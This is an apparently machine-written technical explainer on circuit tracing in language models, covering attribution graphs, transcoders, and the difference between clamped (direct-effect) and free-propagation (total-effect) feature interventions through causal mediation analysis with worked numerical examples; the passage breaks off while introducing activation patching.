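# Constrained and free propagation when intervening on features in traced circuits

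## Attribution graphs and the two kinds of intervention

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at one particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to break trained neural networks into pieces and steps a person can follow. A trace produces an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt in which the nodes are pieces of the computation and the arrows show how strongly one piece influences another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

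The graph describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so researchers need to test its arrows on the original model. They do this by turning one feature up or down and observing what changes further along. They can either hold later parts of the model at the values they had before the change or let the model recompute them. The same change can have a much larger effect under one option than the other.

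### The layers of a language model

The models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. At each token position, a transformer carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Because layers only add to the stream, an early layer's contribution remains available to every later layer and to the final step, which turns the stream into logits (one raw score per candidate token). This matters for interventions because an early component's effect can reach the output without passing through the MLP layers in between.

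The model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many neurons to process information within one token position, while its attention layers move information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head does two separable jobs. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each position draws from the positions before it, and it applies a linear map to the information it moves. Researchers call the part that computes the pattern the QK (query-key) circuit and the linear map the OV (output-value) circuit. Before the stream enters a layer, the model divides it by the normalization denominator, a number that reflects the stream's overall size.

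### Features and transcoders

Neurons would be the obvious nodes for a graph. They make poor ones, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept ends up smeared across many of them. Researchers get around this by training a second network, a sparse dictionary, which re-expresses the model's activations in a much larger set of units, only a few of them active at a time. Those units are the features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open-source library of the same name, write the dictionary in two lines:

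$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of input activations, $z$ is the list of feature activations, and $\tilde{h}'$ is the dictionary's approximation of a target vector. The encoder $W_{enc}$ determines what each feature responds to. The decoder $W_{dec}$ contains one vector per feature, which the feature contributes to the output when it is active. The function $f$ keeps activations non-negative and leaves most of them at zero. $z$ is often 32 or more times longer than $h$. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and the labels are often rough.

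A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations it receives. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Because it imitates the MLP's computation, a researcher can substitute it for the MLP. In the simplest version, the per-layer transcoder, each MLP layer has its own dictionary, whose features contribute only to that layer's output.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder instead. A feature in it takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every layer after it. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations there and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the reconstructed MLP output, the equations are:

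$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The reconstructed output of MLP layer 10 is a sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to 10. A feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and for each later layer. Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for having many active features.

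Cross-layer transcoders are more complex than per-layer ones, but they produce shorter graphs. Models often carry the same information through many layers, and a per-layer transcoder tends to learn a new feature for it at each one, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, so the graph has several nodes for what is conceptually one thing. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at layer 1. Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train, however, and many studies use them.

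### Building a stand-in for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

The simplest way to use such a dictionary is to replace every MLP layer with its reconstruction and run the modified model. For the 18-layer model, the modified version gave the same most likely next token as the underlying model (the original network, the one to be explained) on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts where the underlying model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so half is better than it sounds. The modified model is still a weak basis for explaining a given output,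 because each layer's errors feed into the next and compound.

Their fix is the local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. The recipe goes like this:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators.
2. Rewrite each MLP output as the sum of what the active features contribute to it.
3. Subtract that sum from the recorded MLP output. The difference is the error term, and it goes back in as a constant.
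4. Put the recorded attention patterns and normalization denominators in as constants too, so that nothing later can change them.

After this, every activation and logit matches the underlying model exactly on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the dictionary is good, because even a very poor transcoder would match exactly, with very large error terms.

In the graph, the error terms appear as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and when they dominate, the trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input.

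### Why the arrows are linear

The freezing is meant to make the direct influence of one feature on another a simple multiplication. Three nonlinear operations in a transformer would otherwise prevent this: the MLP neurons, the computation of attention patterns, and the division by a normalization denominator. Transcoder features replace the neurons, and the attention patterns and denominators are now constants. With its pattern fixed, an attention head only takes a weighted sum over positions and applies its OV map, and both operations are linear.

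The only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the threshold inside each feature. A feature's preactivation, the value that enters its threshold, is an exact linear function of the activations of earlier nodes, but its activation after the threshold is not.

This gives the arrows a precise meaning. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

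where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's preactivation rises per unit of source activation. The preactivation of $t$ is then simply the sum of its incoming edges.

The factor $w_{s \to t}$ is itself a sum over routes. Each route starts at one of the source's decoder vectors, travels up to the target's layer, and ends at the target's encoder vector. At each layer along the way it can do one of two things: stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV map. Written out,

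$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

with $d_s^{\,\ell}$ for the vector the source contributes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ for the target's encoder vector, and $J_{\ell \to t}$ for the Jacobian, a matrix that adds up all the routes between the two places. With per-layer transcoders the outer sum shrinks to a single term, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses that shorter form. No route passes through an MLP layer. Influence of that sort has to go through some other feature, and it shows up in the graph as a chain of two or more arrows.

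Suppose, for example, that the source has activation 4. Its route along the residual stream contributes 0.5 to $w$ and a route through one attention head contributes 0.25, so $w$ is 0.75 and the edge weight is 3. The target's other incoming edges sum to −0.5, so its preactivation is 2.5. If its threshold is 1, the target is active at 2.5. If the source is then set to zero, the target's preactivation falls by exactly the edge weight, 3, to −0.5. But its activation falls by only 2.5, because it can't go below zero, so the change passed on from the target is also 2.5. Multiplying weights along a chain is therefore only approximate when the change is large enough to push a feature across its threshold.

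### From millions of edges to a readable diagram

A full attribution graph contains the active features, the token embeddings from the prompt, the error nodes and the output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by ranking nodes with an influence score, which estimates how much each node affects the output over all paths. The default setting cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by roughly 20%. For a prompt asking for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", light pruning left 236 nodes and the default left 55.

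The graph is still a lot to take in, and many of its nodes do nearly the same job. In the graph for a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with a D, so the researchers merge the three into a supernode, a group of features with a similar role that they label and later intervene on together. The simplified diagram has a path for each word. For example, "Digital" excites features for saying a D in the right place, which excite features for saying "DAG", which raise the "DAG" logit.

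Grouping features into supernodes takes judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since offered a pipeline for this. Researchers could draw the groups to suit their results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study that applied the method to Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by settling their labels and groups before they measured any intervention.

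### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

The local replacement model is built to reproduce the underlying model's output on its prompt, so matching that output doesn't show that it uses the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it as you move away. Here the prompt is the point of agreement, and changing a feature moves the model away from it.

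The two models can differ in several ways after an intervention. Attention patterns and normalization denominators respond to the change in the underlying model but are fixed in the stand-in. The error terms are also constants in the stand-in, although they represent real computation, some of which may depend on the feature that changed. Finally, features that were inactive on the prompt, and so have no node in the graph, may activate in the underlying model and compensate for the change.

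The dictionary may also have learned to reach the same answer as the model by a different route. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. The shorter, tidier cross-layer graph shows none of this reinforcement. If the underlying model works that way, the cross-layer graph has the mechanism wrong, even though its output is perfect.

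Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to a perturbation. They check it afterwards by experiment rather than assuming it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Changing a feature, and deciding what else may move

A feature intervention takes place in the underlying model, with the transcoder serving as a guide to what to edit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the version for per-layer transcoders. They compute the feature activations $z$ at some layer, alter the entries they care about to get $z'$, and convert the difference back into the model's own terms:

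$$\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

They then add $\Delta$ to the output of the corresponding MLP layer as the model runs. This leaves the rest of that output unchanged, including the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

A researcher can set a feature to zero, multiply it, or switch on a feature that was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues often push features to a negative multiple of their original value, because zeroing them often changes the output too little. They suspect that features and interventions only partly capture the real mechanism. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to many layers, so the edit has to cover a range of them.

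After choosing what to change, a researcher must still decide how the rest of the network may respond. The smallest graph in which this matters has two arrows. Feature A, in an early layer, excites feature B in a middle layer, and B raises the logit of token X. Lindsey and colleagues traced roughly this structure for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where Dallas features excite Texas features, which help produce "Austin". Suppose a researcher suppresses A and wants to know how this affects the logit of X.

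In one run, the researcher clamps the MLP layer containing B, holding its output at the value recorded on the untouched prompt while the rest of the network runs. B's activation still falls because its input has changed, but nothing after B receives the weaker signal. If she also clamps the later MLP layers, A can affect X only directly, through the residual stream and attention heads.

In the other run, which uses free propagation, she lets B change. The MLP layer containing B computes from the altered residual stream, so B's contribution drops, and every later layer recomputes with that drop in its input. X loses any support it had from A, including support through paths missing from the graph. She has to choose separately whether to recompute the attention patterns too.

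The clamped run measures how much weakening A changes X when the stages in between are held at their original values, and the free run measures the change when those stages can respond. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, calls these the direct and total effects. If the chain in the graph is right and A has no other route to X, X should barely change in the clamped run and drop clearly in the free run. A researcher who ran only the clamped version might therefore conclude that A is irrelevant. The free run alone would show that A matters, but not whether its effect passes through B.

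Many experiments fall between these extremes. The constrained patching of Ameisen and colleagues clamps MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers and lets later MLP layers recompute, so the result depends partly on where the range ends. Hanna and colleagues' library offers constrained patching, a direct-effects mode and iterative patching. Iterative patching is the default and recomputes feature values layer by layer after the change.

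Hanna and Ameisen ran both kinds of test on the same features in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they traced continues with "an". In the graph, a feature for "accountant" excites features for saying "an", which raise the logit of "an". When they zeroed features like the accountant one and let later features respond, the models became less likely to produce "an" where it was correct. Multiplying the features by five on examples the models had got wrong made the correct "an" much more likely. When they repeated the interventions with the model's other features frozen, zeroing reduced the probability of "an" less, and multiplying hurt about as often as it helped. The direct effect of "accountant" on "an" can't explain the first set of results, so much of the effect must pass through the features in between.

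## Direct, indirect and total effects, with a worked example

Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of free and frozen features is a mediation analysis, a method statisticians developed mostly for medicine and the social sciences. It measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through the variables in between. The result depends on what the researcher holds fixed, and the direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect.

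### Four kinds of effect

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the definitions that researchers later applied to language models. In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it, which also affects the disease. The drug is the source, aspirin is the mediator, and recovery is the outcome.

The definitions use do-notation, in which $do(X = x)$ means intervening to set $X$ to $x$, regardless of what would normally determine it. The source's original value is $x^*$ and its new value is $x$. $Y_x(u)$ is the outcome for unit $u$ under $do(X = x)$, where a unit is one patient or, for a language model, one prompt. $Z_x(u)$ is the mediator's value under the same intervention, and $Y_{x,z}(u)$ is the outcome under $do(X = x, Z = z)$.

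| Effect | Definition | With the drug and the aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y_x(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$ | Give the drug and let the patient take aspirin as usual |
| Controlled direct | $Y_{x,z}(u) - Y_{x^*,z}(u)$ | Compare drug with no drug at the same prescribed dose $z$ of aspirin |
| Natural direct | $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$ | Give the drug, but keep aspirin at what the patient took without it |
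| Natural indirect | $Y_{x^*,\,Z_x(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$ | Withhold the drug, but give the aspirin the patient would have taken with it |

Robins and Greenland had already used essentially the same idea of a direct effect in epidemiology in 1992, as Pearl acknowledges. Their analysis also covered nonlinear systems. Pearl added a way to define effects along chosen paths.

A researcher can block an indirect route by holding its mediator fixed. She can't block the direct route this way because it has no mediator, so to measure the natural indirect effect she has to leave the source unchanged and change the mediator instead.

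In a circuit experiment, the source is a feature, $x^*$ is its recorded activation on the prompt, and $x$ is the value the researcher sets. The mediators are other features, or the layers that contain them, and the outcome is a logit or a later feature. Clamping every mediator to its recorded value gives the natural direct effect, and free propagation gives the total effect. Measuring the indirect effect requires another run, with the source feature held at $x^*$ and the mediators set to the values they had under free propagation.

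### From patients to prompts

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models to find which parts of GPT-2 and several similar models carry gender bias. Their source was a word in the prompt. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of roughly 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect on this prompt is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or 92.6.

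To find the direct effect around a neuron, they replaced "nurse" with "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". To find the indirect effect through the neuron, they kept "nurse" and gave the neuron its value for "man". They did the same for attention heads, using each head's attention weights as the mediator. On a set of pronoun problems, changing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small moved the output as much as changing all of them.

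This kind of analysis suits a network better than a patient, because nobody can observe how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it. Pearl, citing Robins and Greenland, adds that measuring natural direct effects in a population requires testing the same people with and without the treatment. Comparing two separate groups isn't enough, even if they are carefully randomized. Vig and colleagues note that a model avoids this problem because a researcher can run the same prompt under any intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines total, direct and indirect effects for a deterministic network as differences between runs, without averaging over a population.

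### Why the natural and controlled direct effects coincide

A drug's natural direct effect on a patient can be zero even when its controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The patient's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug he takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. But if a doctor prescribes aspirin whether or not he gets the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that aspirin dose is not zero.

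On one deterministic prompt, a researcher who clamps mediators to their clean values (the ones from the unmodified run) gets both effects at once. Put $z = Z_{x^*}(u)$ into the controlled direct effect:

$$Y_{x,z}(u) - Y_{x^*,z}(u) = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)$$

The second term on the left simplifies because setting a mediator to the value it already has changes nothing. The right-hand side is the natural direct effect. Pearl's formula for averages leads to the same place. When nothing confounds the relationships between the variables, it reads

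$$NDE = \sum_z \big[E(Y \mid x, z) - E(Y \mid x^*, z)\big]\,P(z \mid x^*)$$

which is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs under the original condition. A mediator in a deterministic network has only one value on a given prompt, so that value gets all the weight.

In general, natural effects can't be written in ordinary do-notation, because the mediator is held at a value that differs from unit to unit. For a single prompt, the researcher can look up that value and write it in, as in $do(a = 0, b = 4)$.

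The equality depends on which values she clamps the mediators to. If she holds them at zero, or at their averages over many prompts, she measures a controlled direct effect at some other setting. The result can differ, and the mediators may never take that combination of values on a real prompt.

### Three features and a logit

These effects can differ greatly, as a small invented network shows. Feature $a$ excites feature $b$, and both raise a logit $y$. A third feature, $r$, is a backup that also raises $y$ when active, but $b$ inhibits it, so it stays inactive while $b$ is strong.

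$$b = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a - 2), \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - b), \qquad y = a + 2b + 2r$$

ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. On the prompt in question $a = 2$, so $b = 4$, $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ and $y = 2 + 8 + 0 = 10$. Suppose a researcher now sets $a$ to 0. Whether $b$ and $r$ may respond makes a large difference:

| Run with $a = 0$ | $b$ | $r$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
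|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ and $r$ clamped | 4 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| $b$ free, $r$ clamped | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| $b$ and $r$ free | 0 | 3 | 6 | −4 |

With both mediators clamped, $y$ loses only the 2 that it got directly from $a$, so the direct effect is −2. Releasing $b$ also removes the 8 that $b$ contributed. Releasing $r$ as well lets the backup switch on and restore 6, so the total effect is −4.

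So the partly clamped run produces the largest change, well outside the range between the direct and total effects, because the two routes have opposite signs. Pearl gives a medical example, taken from Hesslow, in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly while also lowering the risk of it by preventing pregnancy, which encourages thrombosis. Something like $r$ also occurs in language models, where researchers call the compensation after an ablation the Hydra effect.

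In the graph, the weight from $a$ to $y$ is 1. The weight from $a$ to $b$ is 3 and the weight from $b$ to $y$ is 2, so the path through $b$ contributes 6 per unit of $a$. The two paths add up to 7 per unit. Since $a$ falls by 2, the graph's predicted total effect on $y$ is −14, but the measured total effect is −4.

The 10-point difference has two sources. Four points arise because multiplying the weights counts a fall of 6 in $b$, from 4 to −2, but the threshold stops $b$ at 0. The other 6 come from $r$, which was inactive on the prompt and so has no node in the graph.

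For small changes the prediction is exact. Reducing $a$ from 2 to 1.9 lowers $y$ by 0.7, as the weights predict. The prediction stays exact until $a$ reaches 5/3, where $b$ falls to 3 and $r$ is about to switch on. Below that point $r$ offsets any further drop in $b$, so $y$ is $a + 6$. Larger reductions in $a$ then increase the error. Setting $a$ to −2, a kind of negative steering that Ameisen and colleagues often use, changes $y$ by −6, whereas the weights predict −28.

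The graph's two arrows out of $a$ are correct, and so is its arrow from $b$ to $y$, but a researcher who had only the graph and the free run might reject the graph because −4 is far from −14. Clamping $r$ would show that the arrows are correct, because it brings the measured change to −10 and leaves only $b$'s threshold to explain. If she had only the run with $r$ clamped, she would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on $a$.

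Ameisen and colleagues describe a real circuit in which this blind spot matters. Features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining a confident wrong answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would activate, and $r$ is such a feature.

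### When the parts don't add up

The natural indirect effect through $b$ and $r$ together is the change in $y$ when $a$ stays at 2 and the mediators take their values from the free run, $b = 0$ and $r = 3$. Then $y = 2 + 0 + 6 = 8$, a change of −2. Here the direct and indirect effects, −2 and −2, sum to the total of −4 because $y$ is a sum in which $a$ and the mediators have separate terms.

If y is a product instead of that sum, the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total effect. Let $y = a \cdot b$ with $b = 2a$, and lower $a$ from 2 to 1. Before the change, $b = 4$ and $y = 8$.

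- Direct effect: $a$ falls to 1 while $b$ stays at 4, so $y = 4$, a change of −4.
- Indirect effect: $a$ stays at 2 while $b$ falls to 2, so $y = 4$, again a change of −4.
- Total effect: both change, so $y = 1 \cdot 2 = 2$, a change of −6.

The direct and indirect effects sum to −8 and overshoot the total by 2. Expanding the product shows where the 2 comes from:

$$(a + \Delta a)(b + \Delta b) - ab = b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

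The first two terms on the right are the direct and indirect effects. The last is an interaction, $(-1)(-2) = 2$, which appears only when both variables change. The direct effect also depends on the value at which $b$ is clamped. It is −4 when $b$ is held at 4 and zero when $b$ is held at 0.

Pearl proves an identity that repairs the sum in every case:

$$TE(x^* \to x) = NDE(x^* \to x) - NIE(x \to x^*)$$

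The total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, the reverse change raises $a$ from 1 back to 2, starting from $b = 2$ and $y = 2$. To measure its indirect effect, we hold $a$ at 1 and set $b$ to 4, the value it would take if $a$ were 2. This raises $y$ from 2 to 4, an indirect effect of 2. Subtracting this from the direct effect of −4 gives the total effect of −6. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

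Subtracting a clamped run from a free run measures how much the mediators matter once the source has already changed. This differs from the natural indirect effect. In the product example, the subtraction gives −6 − (−4) = −2, while the natural indirect effect is −4. Both quantities are valid, and some statisticians define the indirect effect by this subtraction so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect.

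The direct and indirect effects can both be zero while the total effect is not. Pearl's patient needs the drug and the aspirin together. If aspirin alone does nothing for his disease, then the direct effect (the drug without the aspirin) and the indirect effect (the aspirin without the drug) are both zero, yet he recovers under normal treatment because he takes both. A circuit would produce the same pattern if an output needed two signals at once, one straight from the source and one through a mediator. A researcher who measured only the direct and indirect effects would conclude that the source was irrelevant.

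In a transformer, direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect, because an attention head multiplies the information at each position by an attention weight, and one feature can influence both. Even so, Vig and colleagues found that the two effects came close to summing to the total, which they call surprising in a nonlinear model. When they changed all the attention heads together, the result differed from the sum of the heads' separate effects by between 0.7% and 11.3%. Those numbers come from swapping one word for another, which leaves the model in states that ordinary text can produce. The interaction term is a product of two changes, so it grows quickly with the size of an intervention, and pushing a feature to several times its original value could easily produce a larger discrepancy.

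### Reading an attribution graph as a set of effects

An edge in an attribution graph is a direct effect in the local replacement model. It is the amount by which the target's preactivation falls if we remove the source and hold every other node fixed. In the worked example, the edge from $a$ to $y$ is 2 × 1 = 2, and removing $a$ with $b$ and $r$ clamped lowered $y$ by 2. The edge is only a prediction of the direct effect in the underlying model.

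A chain of edges corresponds to what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the effect that the source has through one chosen set of paths. To define it, he changes the inputs to each equation rather than the variables themselves. Every arrow on the chosen path passes on its changed value, and every other arrow passes on the original one. The worked example has three paths:

| Path | What $y$ receives | $y$ | Effect |
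|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to y$ | $a = 0$, $b = 4$, $r = 0$ | 8 | −2 |
| $a \to b \to y$ | $a = 2$, $b = 0$, $r = 0$ | 2 | −8 |
| $a \to b \to r \to y$ | $a = 2$, $b = 4$, $r = 3$ | 16 | +6 |

Ordinary clamping can't isolate the path through $r$, because $b$ would need two values at the same time. It has to be 0 for $r$ to switch on, but $y$ must still receive $b = 4$. With human subjects, an effect along a path like this is often impossible to estimate, even from a model with no hidden common causes. In a network, a researcher can compute it with path patching, which feeds different values to different components.

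The three path effects sum to the total effect, −4, again because $y$ adds up its inputs. Multiplying the graph's weights along the path $a \to b \to y$ gives −12 instead of the true −8, because the product leaves out the threshold.

A real graph has far too many paths to list. Ameisen and colleagues add them all up with a matrix, and this is where the influence scores behind their pruning come from. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of $A^2$ then sums over all two-step paths between two nodes, an entry of $A^3$ over all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is

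$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the worked example the graph has only $a$, $b$ and $y$. Leaving aside the constant in $b$, all of $b$'s input comes from $a$. The edges into $y$ are 2 from $a$ and 8 from $b$, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. With the nodes in the order $a$, $b$, $y$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

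The total influence of $a$ on $y$ is 1, the sum of 0.2 directly and 1 × 0.8 through $b$. When a graph has several output logits, the researchers average the scores over them, weighting each by its token's probability.

Because $B$ counts every path, it approximates a total effect, as a single edge approximates a direct one, but only loosely. In the example, a score of 1 means that all of $y$'s input in the graph traces back to $a$, yet removing $a$ lowers $y$ by only 4 out of 10. The score is a share, so it can't be read as a number of logits, and it has no sign. Suppose a source adds 5 to a logit directly and subtracts 5 through a mediator. Removing the source leaves the logit unchanged, but each route gets a weight of 0.5, so the influence score is again 1. Ameisen and colleagues find that the scores correlate with measured ablation effects, so such complete cancellation is probably not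 typical.

### "Direct" depends on what counts as a mediator

In the worked example, the direct effect of $a$ is −2 if we treat both $b$ and $r$ as mediators. If we treat $r$ as the only mediator, we clamp $r$ and let everything else respond, including $b$, and the direct effect is −10. Both values are correct for their choice of mediators. The natural indirect effect through $r$ alone is +6, so the total effect is still −10 + 6 = −4.

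This causes the most confusion with attention. The edges of an attribution graph already include paths through attention heads, so an effect that crosses token positions can be a single step.

Many other circuit studies use attention heads as nodes. In those studies, any effect that crosses from one token position to another is indirect, because only a head can carry it across. For example, the 18-layer research model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph, the Michael Jordan features have a direct edge to the "basketball" logit, although they are several tokens before the end of the prompt. If the graph of the same model were redrawn with heads as nodes, that edge would become one or more paths of at least two steps, because the heads would now count as mediators.

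The same goes for an edge within one position. In the earlier example of an edge with weight 3, the residual stream carried 2 and an attention head carried 1. If we treat heads as nodes, only the 2 is a direct effect, but in the attribution graph all 3 are direct.

Vig and colleagues used a head's attention weights as the mediator, while an attribution graph holds those weights constant. An effect that works by changing where a head attends therefore counts as indirect in their analysis but doesn't appear in an attribution graph, either as an edge or as a path.

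The choice of dictionary also shifts the boundary between direct and indirect effects. For the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length from input to output of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones, so some effects that pass through a chain of features in a per-layer graph are direct in the cross-layer graph. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different direct effects for the same input without disagreeing about what the model does, which makes a direct effect hard to interpret unless the researcher states what she held fixed.

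### Patching a whole layer

Suppose a researcher runs a model on two prompts of the same length, then copies the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token position, from the second run into the first. She knows the result in advance. Every later layer now receives what it received in the second run, so the output must be the second run's output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set of states a complete cut. With $T$ for the total effect of switching prompts and $G(C)$ for the effect of copying the whole state at a complete cut $C$, they prove that

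$$G(C) = T$$

exactly, for every pair of prompts. The positions have to line up, and anything else the later layers use, such as the attention mask, must be the same in both runs. They also count the last layer's output at the final position as a complete cut, because only a normalization and the conversion to logits follow it. In mediation terms a complete cut is a complete mediator, one whose indirect effect equals the total. Geiger and colleagues show that this equality amounts to saying that the input can affect the output only through the mediator.

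In the worked example, the pair $\{a, b\}$ is a cut because $r$ and $y$ depend on nothing else. Setting both features to their values from the run with $a = 0$ and recomputing $r$ lowers $y$ by 4, which is the total effect. Feature $b$ alone is not a cut because $y$ also depends directly on $a$, so copying only $b$ lowers $y$ by 2.

The same reasoning applies to feature interventions. Suppose a researcher edits some features, lets the change propagate, and records the full residual stream at a layer after the edit. Copying that residual stream into a clean run on the same prompt reproduces the output of the edited run. This is a useful test of intervention code, since any discrepancy beyond rounding means something is wrong with the setup.

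Most experiments copy much less than a full layer, so the guarantee no longer holds. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two movie-review sentences that differ in an adjective and a verb. Early in a small Qwen model, copying the state at either word moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer did. Partial copies can also exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at both words in layers 14 and 15 produced about 120% of the total effect. Copying both words did not exceed 100% in any of the other six models, so this may be uncommon.

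The overshoot is easier to get with a direction inside a state than with a whole state. At the final position of the Qwen model, a single direction trained for its effect moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In their two-dimensional example, the state changes by $(1, 0)$ and the output's gradient is $(1, 1)$, so copying the whole change gives an effect of 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between those two vectors gives 1.207, and copying the perpendicular part gives −0.207.

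Transcoder features are also directions, and editing a few of them changes only part of a layer's state. A large effect from such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the features carry most of the computation. The effect may depend partly on what the researcher left out or held fixed. In the worked example, she could get the −10 only by keeping the backup switched off.

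## Experiments on attention heads and layers: path patching and ablation

Circuit researchers experimented on attention heads and whole layers before they had transcoder features. By 2023 they were measuring both direct and total effects for the same component on the same prompts, and the two often differed. Much of what researchers know about clamped and free runs comes from explaining these differences.

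### Patching one component

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Vig and colleagues used to measure the indirect effect through a neuron. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that produces the behavior being studied, but gives one component the value it had on a counterfactual prompt that differs in some relevant detail. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the clean prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Jessica". In their counterfactual prompt Ashley gives the drink, so Michael could also be the recipient. If patching a head makes "Jessica" less likely, the head helped to transmit the information that Michael is the giver.

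For a component $n$, a clean prompt $x$ and a counterfactual prompt $x'$, the effect is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x')))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

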